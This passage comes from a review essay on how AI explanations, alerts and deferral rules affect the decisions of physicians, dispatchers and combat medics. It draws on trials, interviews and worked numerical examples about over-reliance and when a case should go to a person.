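Giving physicians options left them less room for their own judgement, although it was meant to leave them more. Physicians given options chose one of them more than twice as often as unaided physicians did (38.5 per cent compared with 15.6), and were no more likely to do so when the options were good. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had the same trouble with a list of five diagnoses. Showing people several suggestions at once seems to fix their attention on those suggestions.

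These results don't show that explanations helped, because the experiment didn't compare advice that came with reasons to advice that didn't. Every group got advice from the same AI, and the experiment varied how much of it they saw and in what form. If anything, the best results came from the display that showed the least.

### What one session cannot show

All these physicians were new, or nearly new, to the AI. After using one for a year, a doctor may have stopped checking it, learned which errors to expect, or grown tired of its alerts. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

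They define four effects that trials should keep apart. Suppose that physicians' decisions are correct at these rates:

| Earlier patients | This patient | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 70% |
| Without AI | With AI | 78% |
| With AI | With AI | 74% |
| With AI | Without AI | 65% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time, 78 − 70 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the further change once physicians are used to it, 74 − 78 = −4 points. Their sum is the global effect, 74 − 70 = 4 points, which is what a hospital would gain by adopting the AI permanently. The skilling effect is the change from the original score when physicians who are used to the AI work without it, 65 − 70 = −5 points. A negative value means that they have lost some of their own skill.

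A one-session experiment measures something close to the first of these and provides almost no information about the others. Its results would lead this hospital to expect a gain of eight points, but the hospital will get four.

Some designs can mislead even over a long trial. If researchers show each physician the AI on some patients and hide it on others, they may be comparing the last two rows of the table. The difference is nine points, more than twice the true benefit, because the AI has made the unaided decisions worse. The sepsis experiment hid the AI on one randomly chosen case, so some of its "unaided" decisions came from physicians who had just been using it. This probably had little effect over half an hour, but it might have a larger one over six months. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the AI throughout, withholding it from others throughout, and starting or stopping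 it at staggered times for the rest.

The error rate is also unnatural. Xu's participants saw a wrong prediction on average once in six images, often enough to keep them suspicious. A clinician whose AI is wrong once in 200 patients may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and her vigilance could be quite different when one occurs. Participants also had only skin photographs, so they couldn't question or examine the patient, which would normally expose a bad suggestion.

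Scoring decisions against an answer key is another limitation where experts disagree. The sepsis study counts a physician with a defensible minority view as wrong because five specialists preferred something else. That simplification is tolerable for fluids and vasopressors, where survival is the common aim, but it would not be for deciding the order in which to treat three casualties. None of these experiments tested explanations on such a choice.

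Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review took place in clinical practice or in conditions close to it. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. In another, an explainable system for grading narrowed neck arteries improved diagnosis at three hospitals. No study in the review measured whether patients fared better.

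## What makes a justification useful to someone with little time?

A justification helps someone with little time if she can check it quickly and it makes her more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. The AI systems that emergency staff have tried mostly show an alert, a score or a coloured marker, and leave them to decide how much to trust it.

### Alerts and scores in the dispatch room

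Emergency medical dispatchers have almost no time to read a justification. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, a study of Norwegian dispatchers, describes a rule requiring them to answer 90 per cent of emergency calls within 10 seconds. The rule made them feel they had to keep each call short. In an earlier study in Oslo, dispatchers who failed to recognise a stroke had spent a median of 55 seconds assessing the patient.

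Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. When the chance passed a threshold, the software showed an alert on the dispatcher's screen in a randomly chosen half of the calls and hid it in the rest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not explain its predictions.

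Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the confirmed cardiac arrests with alerts and 90.5 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software had flagged the arrest about 20 seconds earlier on average.

False alarms may be part of the reason. Of the 2,581 calls in the alert group, 2,122 (82 per cent) did not involve a confirmed arrest. The alerts were still very informative, since 18 per cent of calls with an alert involved an arrest, compared with only about 0.7 per cent of all calls. But the screen showed nothing to help a dispatcher who had just seen four false alerts tell whether the fifth was real.

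The trial also had little chance of detecting a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but they analysed only arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of those, so even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The alerts may have helped somewhat, though dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen.

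If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups but sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who else needs those ambulances.

A later Swedish trial had a better result on a different task. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In about half the situations, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient at highest risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it wasn't.

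The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs that staff recorded later, 68.3 per cent of the time with the marker and 62.5 per cent without it. Choosing at random would have given 55.7 per cent. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the marker and 202 without, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The main result is borderline (*p* = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing only the random numbers they used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether it is significant.

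The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice, and it helped them with a choice they had to make, which was who should get the ambulance. The Copenhagen alert came unrequested and was usually wrong. This difference is a plausible reason why a modest score might help more than a sensitive alarm, though two trials with such different tasks can't establish that it explains the results.

There is little other evidence from practice. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies since 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement. Spangler and colleagues cite several triage tools for patients arriving at an emergency department that researchers have checked against past records, including a readable score called SERP. Such a check can show that a score would have predicted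 who deteriorated, but not that a triage nurse who saw the score would have treated anyone sooner.

### Mass-casualty incidents

When there are many wounded people and few medics, even simple aids often go unused. In *Triage in Action*, Remley, Shackelford and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent military mass-casualty incidents and found that in 93 per cent of them, responders did not use formal triage tools, meaning coloured tags and five-category procedures. Responders preferred to sort the wounded into two groups, such as urgent and non-urgent.

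The paper supports a simpler method that the US military's committee on combat casualty care has adopted. On the first pass, the medic looks only for people who need a life-saving intervention immediately. She checks for massive bleeding first, then airway, breathing and circulation, and finally hypothermia and head injury. On the second pass, she sorts the casualties for evacuation as urgent, priority or routine. A medic who has no time for a coloured tag is unlikely to read a justification as long as a paragraph.

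Software could at least assign the colour for her. DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year contest that ended in November 2026, tested systems of this kind. The winner, RoboScout, is a University of Maryland team whose drones and robot dogs find casualties and measure their pulse and breathing from a distance. Medics see the results as coloured pins on a tablet (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), medics working with RoboScout found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that the comparison team was two medics working alone.

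A pin's location needs no justification because the medic can go there and see whether someone is lying on the ground, but its colour is harder to check. In Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a participant says that a medic will often roll a casualty over to feel for blood on the back, which the robots don't do. A reassuring colour may mean only that the cameras detected nothing. If the pin also showed "back not checked", the medic would know to feel there for blood.

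The contest doesn't show how much the AI's triage advice contributed, since finding people faster could account for most of the benefit. The team also controlled its robots manually for almost 40 per cent of each run. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that RoboScout detected three casualties who had seemed stable but were bleeding internally. According to the article, the programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, warned that the teams still have to test their models on data from real trauma patients.

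In May 2026, the US Army looked more directly at the usefulness of AI triage sensors in a field exercise in Poland. It had chosen six companies from 198 submissions, Hepburn writes in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine*. Planners wanted soldiers to tell them whether the devices gave useful information or got in the way of care, according to EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge*.

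### One hundred decisions

An explanation can make advice more convincing without making it easier to judge. A simple calculation shows when this matters.

Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions with an AI's advice. Her decision is right if she accepts right advice, and wrong if she accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice. If she rejects wrong advice, she finds the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The table compares the same AI when it gives no explanations, persuasive explanations that make all its advice more convincing, and discriminating explanations that help her tell right advice from wrong.

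| Explanation | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions if the AI is right 85 times | Correct decisions if the AI is right 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 74.3 | 64.8 |
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 81.8 | 59.8 |
| Discriminating | 90% | 20% | 84.9 | 76.4 |

For example, if the AI is right 85 times out of 100 and gives no explanation, she accepts 85 × 0.8 = 68 pieces of right advice. She also rejects 15 × 0.6 = 9 pieces of wrong advice and corrects 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 of them, for a total of 74.3 right decisions.

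Persuasion adds 7.5 correct decisions when the AI is strong and removes 5 when it is weak. If *r* is the share of advice that is right, the gain from right advice is 0.15*r* and the loss from wrong advice is 0.5 × 0.7 × (1 − *r*). The two are equal when *r* is 0.7, so a persuasive explanation does harm if the AI is right less than 70 per cent of the time.

An operator who always followed the stronger AI would get 85 decisions right, marginally more than with any of these displays. With the weaker AI, an operator given the discriminating explanation would get 16.4 more decisions right than one who always followed the AI. Such explanations are therefore most useful when the AI is unreliable, and an operator often doesn't know when that is. If an AI that was right 85 times in training is right only 60 times after a chemical attack, an operator would get 22 fewer decisions right with the persuasive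 display and 8.5 fewer with the discriminating one.

The acceptance rates in the table are invented, but many real explanations resemble the persuasive kind. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive version also made people much slower. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), people agreed with 92 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw feature attributions, and with 77 per cent when they saw no explanation.

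Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, but according to the paper this doesn't show that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. The type of explanation may matter. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature attributions increased reliance whether the AI was right or wrong, while examples increased reliance when the AI was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Participants predicted incomes and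 classified biographies, so the study is only indirect evidence about medicine.

### Mistakes that the explanation causes

The totals in the table hide some new mistakes. With the stronger AI, the persuasive explanation leads the operator to accept 12.75 pieces of correct advice that she would otherwise have rejected, but it also leads her to get 5.25 decisions wrong that she would otherwise have got right. A hospital may give these new mistakes more weight than the ones avoided, while the net gain counts them equally.

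*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) presents a simulation that counts such mistakes separately. Its main example is an AI that helps clinicians find cancer in medical images. In one illustration, using the AI on 1,000 patients leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Missed cancers usually prompt a review, so the hospital learns of eight of the ten. Nobody investigates a correct diagnosis, so the hospital probably never learns that the AI was responsible for any of the 25. As a result, the AI can look harmful to the hospital even though it helps more patients than it harms.

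The simulation also covers triage, where images are sorted by the AI's confidence. In one version, the clinician accepts the AI's cancer findings when its confidence is high and reads all other images without it. Patients benefit, and the hospital is accountable for almost no misses caused by the AI. In a second version, the clinician also sees the AI's recommendation and reasons for the other images before deciding. Patients do even better on average, but convincing explanations lead clinicians to miss some cancers, and those mistakes can leave the hospital worse off than it would be without the AI.

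In Lehner and Yeo's simulation, explanations have two effects, which match the two kinds in the table. One makes the clinician more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, and the other makes her more likely to reach the correct one. The simulation shows that a display can improve decisions on average and still cause mistakes that someone will have to defend. It can't show that real explanations help patients, because Lehner and Yeo chose the strength of both effects.

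An explanation can help an operator tell right advice from wrong only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and the operator notices the difference in time.

### She can check it faster than she can decide again

Suppose the medic needs 60 seconds to reassess all three of her casualties and 5 seconds to check one fact that the tablet cites. If the fact is false one time in five, and she reassesses everyone only when it is, she spends an average of 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 seconds. If the check took 50 seconds, the average would be 62, and it would be quicker to ignore the tablet and reassess everyone.

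*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) studied this trade-off with mazes. People worked with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, close to people's own accuracy in pilot tests. Some explanations described the AI's path in words, and others highlighted it on the maze. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path is quick to check. The study's conclusion that explanations can reduce over-reliance may therefore depend on how quickly people can check them. Medicine offers fewer quick checks. A medic can see whether blood is soaking through a bandage, but not whether a chest wound is bleeding inside.

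A justification that is quick to check is useful only if right advice is much more likely to pass the check than wrong advice. Suppose 90 per cent of casualties who need immediate treatment have a fast pulse, but so do 80 per cent of those who can wait. A fast pulse is easy to check, but finding one barely raises the odds that advice to treat immediately is right. Bleeding through a dressing is also easy to check. If 80 per cent of the first group are visibly bleeding this way and only 5 per cent of the second, seeing the blood multiplies those odds by 16, which makes it a good reason to act.

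### It bears on the choice still open

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the group behind the sepsis experiment (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) also studied how different kinds of information affect physicians' thinking. They followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians completing specialist training to think aloud while deciding four complex sepsis cases, three of them with AI. The AI found similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of information.

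| Information from the AI | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Features most typical of similar patients | No influence on anyone's reasoning |
| Features that set this patient apart | Physicians looked harder at conflicting signs |
| Risk score | High or low scores confirmed plans, and middling ones encouraged further tests of how the patient responded |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Helped physicians choose between plans they were weighing |
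| How often clinicians took an action | Physicians doubted plans that few others had followed |
| Whether most clinicians agreed | Agreement tipped close choices, and its absence reassured physicians that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a treatment | Physicians considered it, whatever the AI reported about it |
| Recommended treatment | Physicians accepted, adapted or rejected it, and mostly accepted it when it fitted their own view |

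Information had the most effect when it concerned a decision the physician still had to make. For a man in his seventies who had received a lot of fluid, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

That shows influence, which isn't always a benefit. Naming a treatment was enough to make physicians consider it, so a system that mentions bad options may do harm. Sivaraman and colleagues also didn't score the decisions as right or wrong. With only five or six physicians for each combination of case and display, their observations suggest possible reasons for the physicians' choices but don't measure effects.

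Which information is relevant depends on what the physician is trying to do. One physician thought the predicted risk of death was the obvious thing to show, while another thought mainly about how to get patients off drugs that support blood pressure. Clinicians expected AI information to change nothing when a protocol already determines what to do, such as giving antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis.

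Interviews in other countries had similar results. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output, while the experts emphasised technical details and performance measures. If the output is "treat the leg", the medic still has to decide whether to leave the chest wound half-dressed.

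### It tells her something new

In the intensive care study, nobody seemed to use the features most typical of similar patients, which were the closest thing in the study to an ordinary feature explanation. A specialist who has just read that a patient has low blood pressure and an infection learns little from being told that these are typical of sepsis.

Physicians found unusual features more useful. For one woman, the AI highlighted a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this took extra time to resolve the contradiction and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. Checking the AI's information against the rest of the record led them to a bolder plan than that information alone would have suggested.

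Information can be new to the person deciding even if it has already been recorded. A busy physician may have overlooked the old diagnosis on page nine. A fall in blood pressure since the medic last looked at a casualty is new to her, even though the tablet has displayed every reading.

Some physicians also valued confirmation. One was reassured that most clinicians had made the choice she was inclined to make. Reassurance may help a physician who is hesitating over a good plan, but it may also encourage a physician to go ahead with a bad plan that many others have followed. Useful confirmation would come from evidence the physician hasn't already used.

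### It shows when the system is likely to be wrong

Developers often state a system's overall accuracy, but that figure is the same for every patient. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a controlled study with 272 participants. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding the system any better. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

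Suppose the medic's tablet estimates blood loss correctly for 85 per cent of casualties overall, but for only 24 of the 40 (60 per cent) most similar to the man with the leg wound. She should trust its estimate for him only as much as one from the weaker AI in the 100-decision example. With only 40 cases, the true rate for casualties like him could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent, but 60 per cent is still a much better guide than 85.

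A system that uses case-based reasoning already retrieves similar cases, so it is well suited to reporting the AI's track record on them. It also needs recorded outcomes, which many case bases lack, and a similarity measure that captures what makes the AI fail. Even then, a medic's tablet can have a track record of estimating blood loss, but not of choosing correctly between treating one soldier's leg wound and a comrade's chest wound.

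Warnings about reliability don't always change behaviour. In the Swedish ambulance trial, the model's red and orange markers were informative. It picked the sickest patient 78.5 per cent of the time when it was confident and 67.4 per cent when it wasn't. Yet dispatchers followed its confident and less confident choices almost equally often, 81.7 and 80.3 per cent of the time. This may have been reasonable, though Spangler and colleagues present it as a failure of the marker. Even at low confidence, the model did better than the 62.5 per cent that dispatchers achieved without it. Following the model every time would have given 72.2 per cent, compared with 71.8 per cent for following it only when it was confident and otherwise keeping the dispatchers' actual choices.

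A warning is most useful when it identifies cases in which the dispatcher would probably do better than the model. "On cases like this, dispatchers were right more often than the model" is therefore more useful than "Low confidence", because it compares her likely accuracy with the model's.

### It appears when she wants it

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. Half asked for simple, short and optional explanations. The researchers concluded that junior staff may use explanations to learn, while senior staff look at them mainly when the software's output differs from what they expected or offers something new.

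Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, based on interviews with 15 German heart-care professionals. Most preferred SHAP's graphs to counterfactuals and rules, but no single method met all their needs, so the researchers suggest a quick overview with further detail on request. In the intensive care study, physicians likewise wanted to form their own impression before the AI pointed out anything unusual.

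These are preferences, and clinicians' opinions of explanations have often been a poor guide to how the explanations affect their decisions. Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two methods that produced different reasons for the same alert. The clinicians didn't mind this as long as the alert was right, and most said they would examine the patient anyway. The alert was right in both scenarios, so the interviews can't show whether a poor explanation would have helped anyone spot a false alert.

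There is still a good argument for showing reasons when the medic and the tablet disagree. If the tablet recommends treating the leg and she was already going to, reading the reason takes time and doesn't change what she does. If she was going to stay with the chest wound, the reason might change her mind or reveal the tablet's mistake. This requires the software to detect what she intends to do. Asking her to enter a choice first would take several seconds, but the software could instead infer it from which casualty she is still working on.

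The drawback is that she and the AI can agree and both be wrong, and a display that appears only when they disagree would never prompt her to check. One remedy is to show a warning whenever the system has a poor record on similar cases, regardless of her choice. In another version of Lehner and Yeo's simulation, the clinician reads every image first and consults the AI only when unsure. This worked well for both patients and the hospital, assuming an AI-caused miss costs the hospital half as much as before. But it depends on clinicians knowing when to be unsure, and an overconfident clinician would never consult the AI.

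### Rewriting a justification

Suppose the medic is dressing the chest wound when her tablet shows this text:

*Casualty 1 is the highest priority. He has a rapid pulse and heavy bleeding. This ranking follows accepted triage principles. The system is 85 per cent accurate.*

The tablet's justification contains nothing obviously false and sounds like something a competent medic would say, but it would sound much the same if the tablet were wrong.

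| Original line | Problem | Rewritten line |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty 1 is the highest priority. | It doesn't name an action or mention what she would have to stop doing. | Leave the chest wound and put a tourniquet on the left leg now. |
| He has a rapid pulse and heavy bleeding. | She saw the bleeding when she arrived, and all three casualties may have a rapid pulse. | His blood pressure has fallen from 110 to 85 since you began the chest. Look at the leg. If the bleeding has stopped, finish the chest first. |
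| This ranking follows accepted triage principles. | Different principles give different rankings, and the line hides which one the system used. | This puts saving the most lives ahead of staying with your patient. |
| The system is 85 per cent accurate. | The figure isn't about this casualty, and a ranking that experts dispute has no agreed accuracy. | The blood-loss estimate was right for 24 of 40 similar casualties. |

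The new version is longer, so the tablet shouldn't show it all at once. The first screen could read: *Tourniquet on the left leg now. Check it first, as this estimate is often wrong. If the bleeding has stopped, finish the chest.* The system's record on similar casualties is poor, so the warning belongs on that screen whether or not she agrees with the advice. The exact figures and the line about priorities can appear if she taps the screen or keeps working on the chest.

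Every line also has to describe accurately how the system ranks. Before the tablet shows her the instruction to finish the chest if the bleeding has stopped, the software should rerun the ranking with that fact changed and confirm that the order reverses. It should cite saving the most lives as the reason only if that priority decided the ranking. Otherwise the rewritten text would be more persuasive than the original without being more accurate.

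Researchers could test whether it works by giving medics both versions, making the advice wrong in some cases, and counting how often the medics accept correct and incorrect advice.

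## Which decisions should go to the AI, and which to a person?

Even a good justification takes time to read, so a hospital may do better to let the AI decide some cases without anyone reading one. Under a deferral rule, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The simplest such rule sends each case to whichever has the lower expected loss, counting both the harm from mistakes and the person's time.

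### The deferral rule

Applying the rule to a case takes five steps:

1. Estimate the AI's chance of error on this case, *a*.
2. Estimate the person's chance of error on it, *h*.
3. Put a cost on an error, *C*.
4. Put a cost on the person's review, *R*, including any harm from the delay.
5. Send the case to the cheaper of the two.

The AI's expected cost is *a* × *C*, and the person's is *h* × *C* + *R*. The AI should therefore decide when *a* × *C* is less than *h* × *C* + *R*, which is the same as

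*a* − *h* < *R*/*C*

If an error costs 100 units and a human review costs 2, *R*/*C* is 0.02. The AI should then decide whenever its error rate is less than 2 percentage points above the person's.

| Request | AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if the person decides | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 1% | 1 | 3 | AI |
| Slightly unusual | 5% | 4% | 5 | 6 | AI |
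| Very unusual | 9% | 4% | 9 | 6 | Person |

The AI handles the slightly unusual request even though it makes more mistakes than the person, because a review would not prevent enough harm to justify it.

The loss from having a person review a request depends on what else that person could be doing. If a dispatcher has six callers waiting, a review might add a loss of 10 units, and the AI should then take the very unusual request as well (a total loss of 9 units, compared with 14 for review). This makes sense as long as the error rates are right. But after an explosion or a chemical attack, when everyone is busy, the patients may also be unlike those in the AI's training data. The rule would then give the AI its hardest cases when its estimated error rate is least reliable.

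The answer also depends on whose losses the formula includes. In an illustrative calculation by Lehner and Yeo, using an AI raises the average value of a cancer clinic's diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 units per patient. But when reviewers blame the AI for a missed cancer, the clinic loses 30 units on top of the usual 10, because it may face criticism or a lawsuit. Losses like these reduce the clinic's average to 0.15, below the 0.18 it gets without the AI, so it has a reason to reject an AI that helps its patients.

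We can't assign values to *a* and *h* for a decision that has no right answer. We can use the rule to decide whether software or the medic should estimate blood loss, but not which of them should choose between treating the leg wound and treating the comrade's chest wound.

### Learning when to defer

Software can learn the error rates from past cases that both the AI and clinicians have judged. One system, CoDoC, uses the confidence scores of an existing AI to decide when to rely on it and when to ask a clinician. Suppose a hospital groups its past scans by the AI's estimated chance of disease, and the AI reports disease whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. With the same costs as before, the results might look like this:

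| AI's estimated chance of disease | AI wrong | Radiologist wrong | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if the radiologist decides | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 2% | 3% | 2 | 5 | AI |
| 20–50% | 30% | 12% | 30 | 14 | Radiologist |
| 50–80% | 30% | 29% | 30 | 31 | AI |
| Over 80% | 4% | 5% | 4 | 7 | AI |

The AI is wrong equally often in the two middle groups, but only one of them goes to the radiologist. In the other, she is wrong almost as often as the AI, so having her read those scans would improve accuracy very little. A simpler system that referred every case where the AI was unsure would send her both groups.

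*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) compared learned deferral with passing on patients by uncertainty alone. In one test, a network used medical records to identify patients with other serious illnesses. Without deferral, its F1 score was 0.70, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1. Learned deferral raised the score to 0.82 on the patients the network kept, but it had to pass 54 per cent of patients to people. A version that also used the network's uncertainty passed on 49 per cent. Using uncertainty alone brought only a minor benefit.

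A score of 0.82 on half the patients isn't enough to show that patients as a whole did better, because that also depends on how well people judged the other half and what those people would otherwise have been doing.

A more recent system deferred far less. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes software that stages liver scarring from CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring, so there was reason to use both. The combined system cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74 to 92 per cent. On a scale where 1 means ranking patients perfectly by stage, it scored 0.92 on the internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones. It performed about as well as an ultrasound test of liver stiffness.

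Deferral also avoids some of the problems with advice. If a radiologist receives a scan without the AI's answer, a wrong answer can't influence her. But she also loses the benefit of a right one, so a hospital should measure her error rate under the arrangement it plans to use.

### The person left with the hard cases

Deferring only the hard cases to a person changes that person's job. Suppose a radiologist reads 900 easy scans, which take a minute each, and 100 hard ones, which take 11 minutes each. She misreads 2 per cent of the easy scans and 20 per cent of the hard ones, or 38 in all. If the AI takes all the easy scans, she has 90 per cent fewer scans but only 45 per cent less work, because the hard ones took 1,100 of her 2,000 minutes. Her error rate rises from 3.8 to 20 per cent, although she reads each scan as well as before. A manager who saw only those two error rates might conclude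 that she had become careless, or that the AI should take her remaining cases too.

She may get worse. Her old error rates were measured when she saw hundreds of normal scans and could compare the strange ones with them. Without that practice she may lose skill, and Wang and Baiocchi, in their review of repeated exposure to algorithms, recommend that trials measure this loss separately. She may also tire faster when every scan is difficult. If her error rate on the hard scans rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the software will keep sending her cases based on the old figure.

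One remedy is to also send her a random sample of the easy cases. In the table above, a scan in the lowest group adds 5 units to the total if she reads it and 2 if the AI does. Sending her 40 of 800 such scans would therefore raise the total by 120 units, slightly more than one error would. In return, she would stay in practice, and the hospital could check both her error rate and the AI's on cases that only the AI would otherwise read.

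### What the person can tell apart

In the examples so far, software decides who takes each case. Often, though, a clinician decides based on what she can observe, before seeing what the AI would do. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best AI for her to delegate to then depends on which cases she can tell apart.

Their worked example is abstract, but its numbers could be doses of a drug. Only the clinician can see which of four types a patient belongs to, and only the AI can see which of four patterns the blood tests show. All 16 combinations are equally common, and the table gives the right dose for each. The last two rows give the doses that two possible AIs would choose.

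| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Type B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Type C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Type D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| *General AI* | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| *Specialised AI* | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

The loss from a wrong dose is the square of its difference from the right dose. The clinician on her own does best by giving each type its average right dose, which is 12 for types A, B and D and 40 for type C. Her average loss is then 204. The general AI gives each blood pattern its average right dose, for an average loss of 202.

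The clinician and the general AI do much better together. The clinician always gets type C right, so she keeps those patients and hands over the rest, which lowers the average loss to 54.5. But the general AI's doses are still pushed up because its averages include type C patients. The specialised AI leaves them out, which lowers the loss to 5.3. If the specialised AI had to treat everyone, its loss would be 268, higher than the general AI's, so a hospital that tested each AI without the clinician would choose the wrong one.

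If the clinician couldn't recognise type C, she would have to hand over every patient or none. The general AI would then be the better choice, at 202 compared with 268.

Designers therefore have to work out which kinds of patient to leave to the clinician. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large version of it quickly. It is manageable in some circumstances, such as when the person or the AI observes only a few features. Designers can also release an AI, see which cases people hand over to it, retrain it on those and repeat. In simulations this often worked well, but it could settle on a design that no small change would improve, even though dividing the cases differently would.

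The model assumes that the clinician knows whether she or the AI does better on each type of patient. She might learn this over months of repeat prescriptions, but a medic using a new tablet in her first mass-casualty incident has not had the chance. Telling the medic the AI's record on similar casualties would help. So would anything that helps her recognise a type C patient, though adding a display for this could also change which AI is best.

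### Values, accuracy and reach

Whether to delegate a decision to an AI depends on more than its accuracy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) considers how far the AI's values differ from those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. The paper concludes that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires almost perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its beliefs. For a particular kind of problem, delegating can be better even if the AI's values differ substantially, because it may know more or be able to do more.

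Suppose a medic has 100 decisions to make. In 90 of them only the facts matter, and she gets 80 per cent right while the AI gets 92 per cent. In the other 10 her priorities and the AI's conflict, and the AI always chooses against hers. By her own standards, she would make 72 + 10 = 82 good decisions and the AI would make 82.8, so she would do slightly better to hand over everything. If 20 of the 100 decisions involved such conflicts, she would make 84 good decisions and the AI 73.6, so she should keep them all.

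If the medic can recognise the conflicts as they arise, she can make those decisions herself and leave the rest to the AI. With 10 conflicts, the AI would make 82.8 good decisions and she would make 10, for a total of 92.8, far more than either would make alone. In the Moment tries to make delegation more attractive by bringing the AI's priorities closer to the medic's. Helping her recognise when priorities matter might help as much, and it doesn't require a profile of her.

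A decision might also go to the AI because it can contact many places at once. An AI that can simultaneously ask every hospital in the region for a free bed might save a casualty whom a medic with one radio could not, even if the medic had better judgement.

### Precedents as a boundary

A case base offers a way to recognise those decisions. The software can follow a simple procedure:

1. Retrieve the five most similar past cases, leaving out artificial ones.
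2. If even the closest falls below a minimum similarity, pass the decision to a person.
3. If fewer than four of the five cases agree on what to do, pass it to a person.
4. Otherwise, let the AI decide, and store the five cases with the decision.

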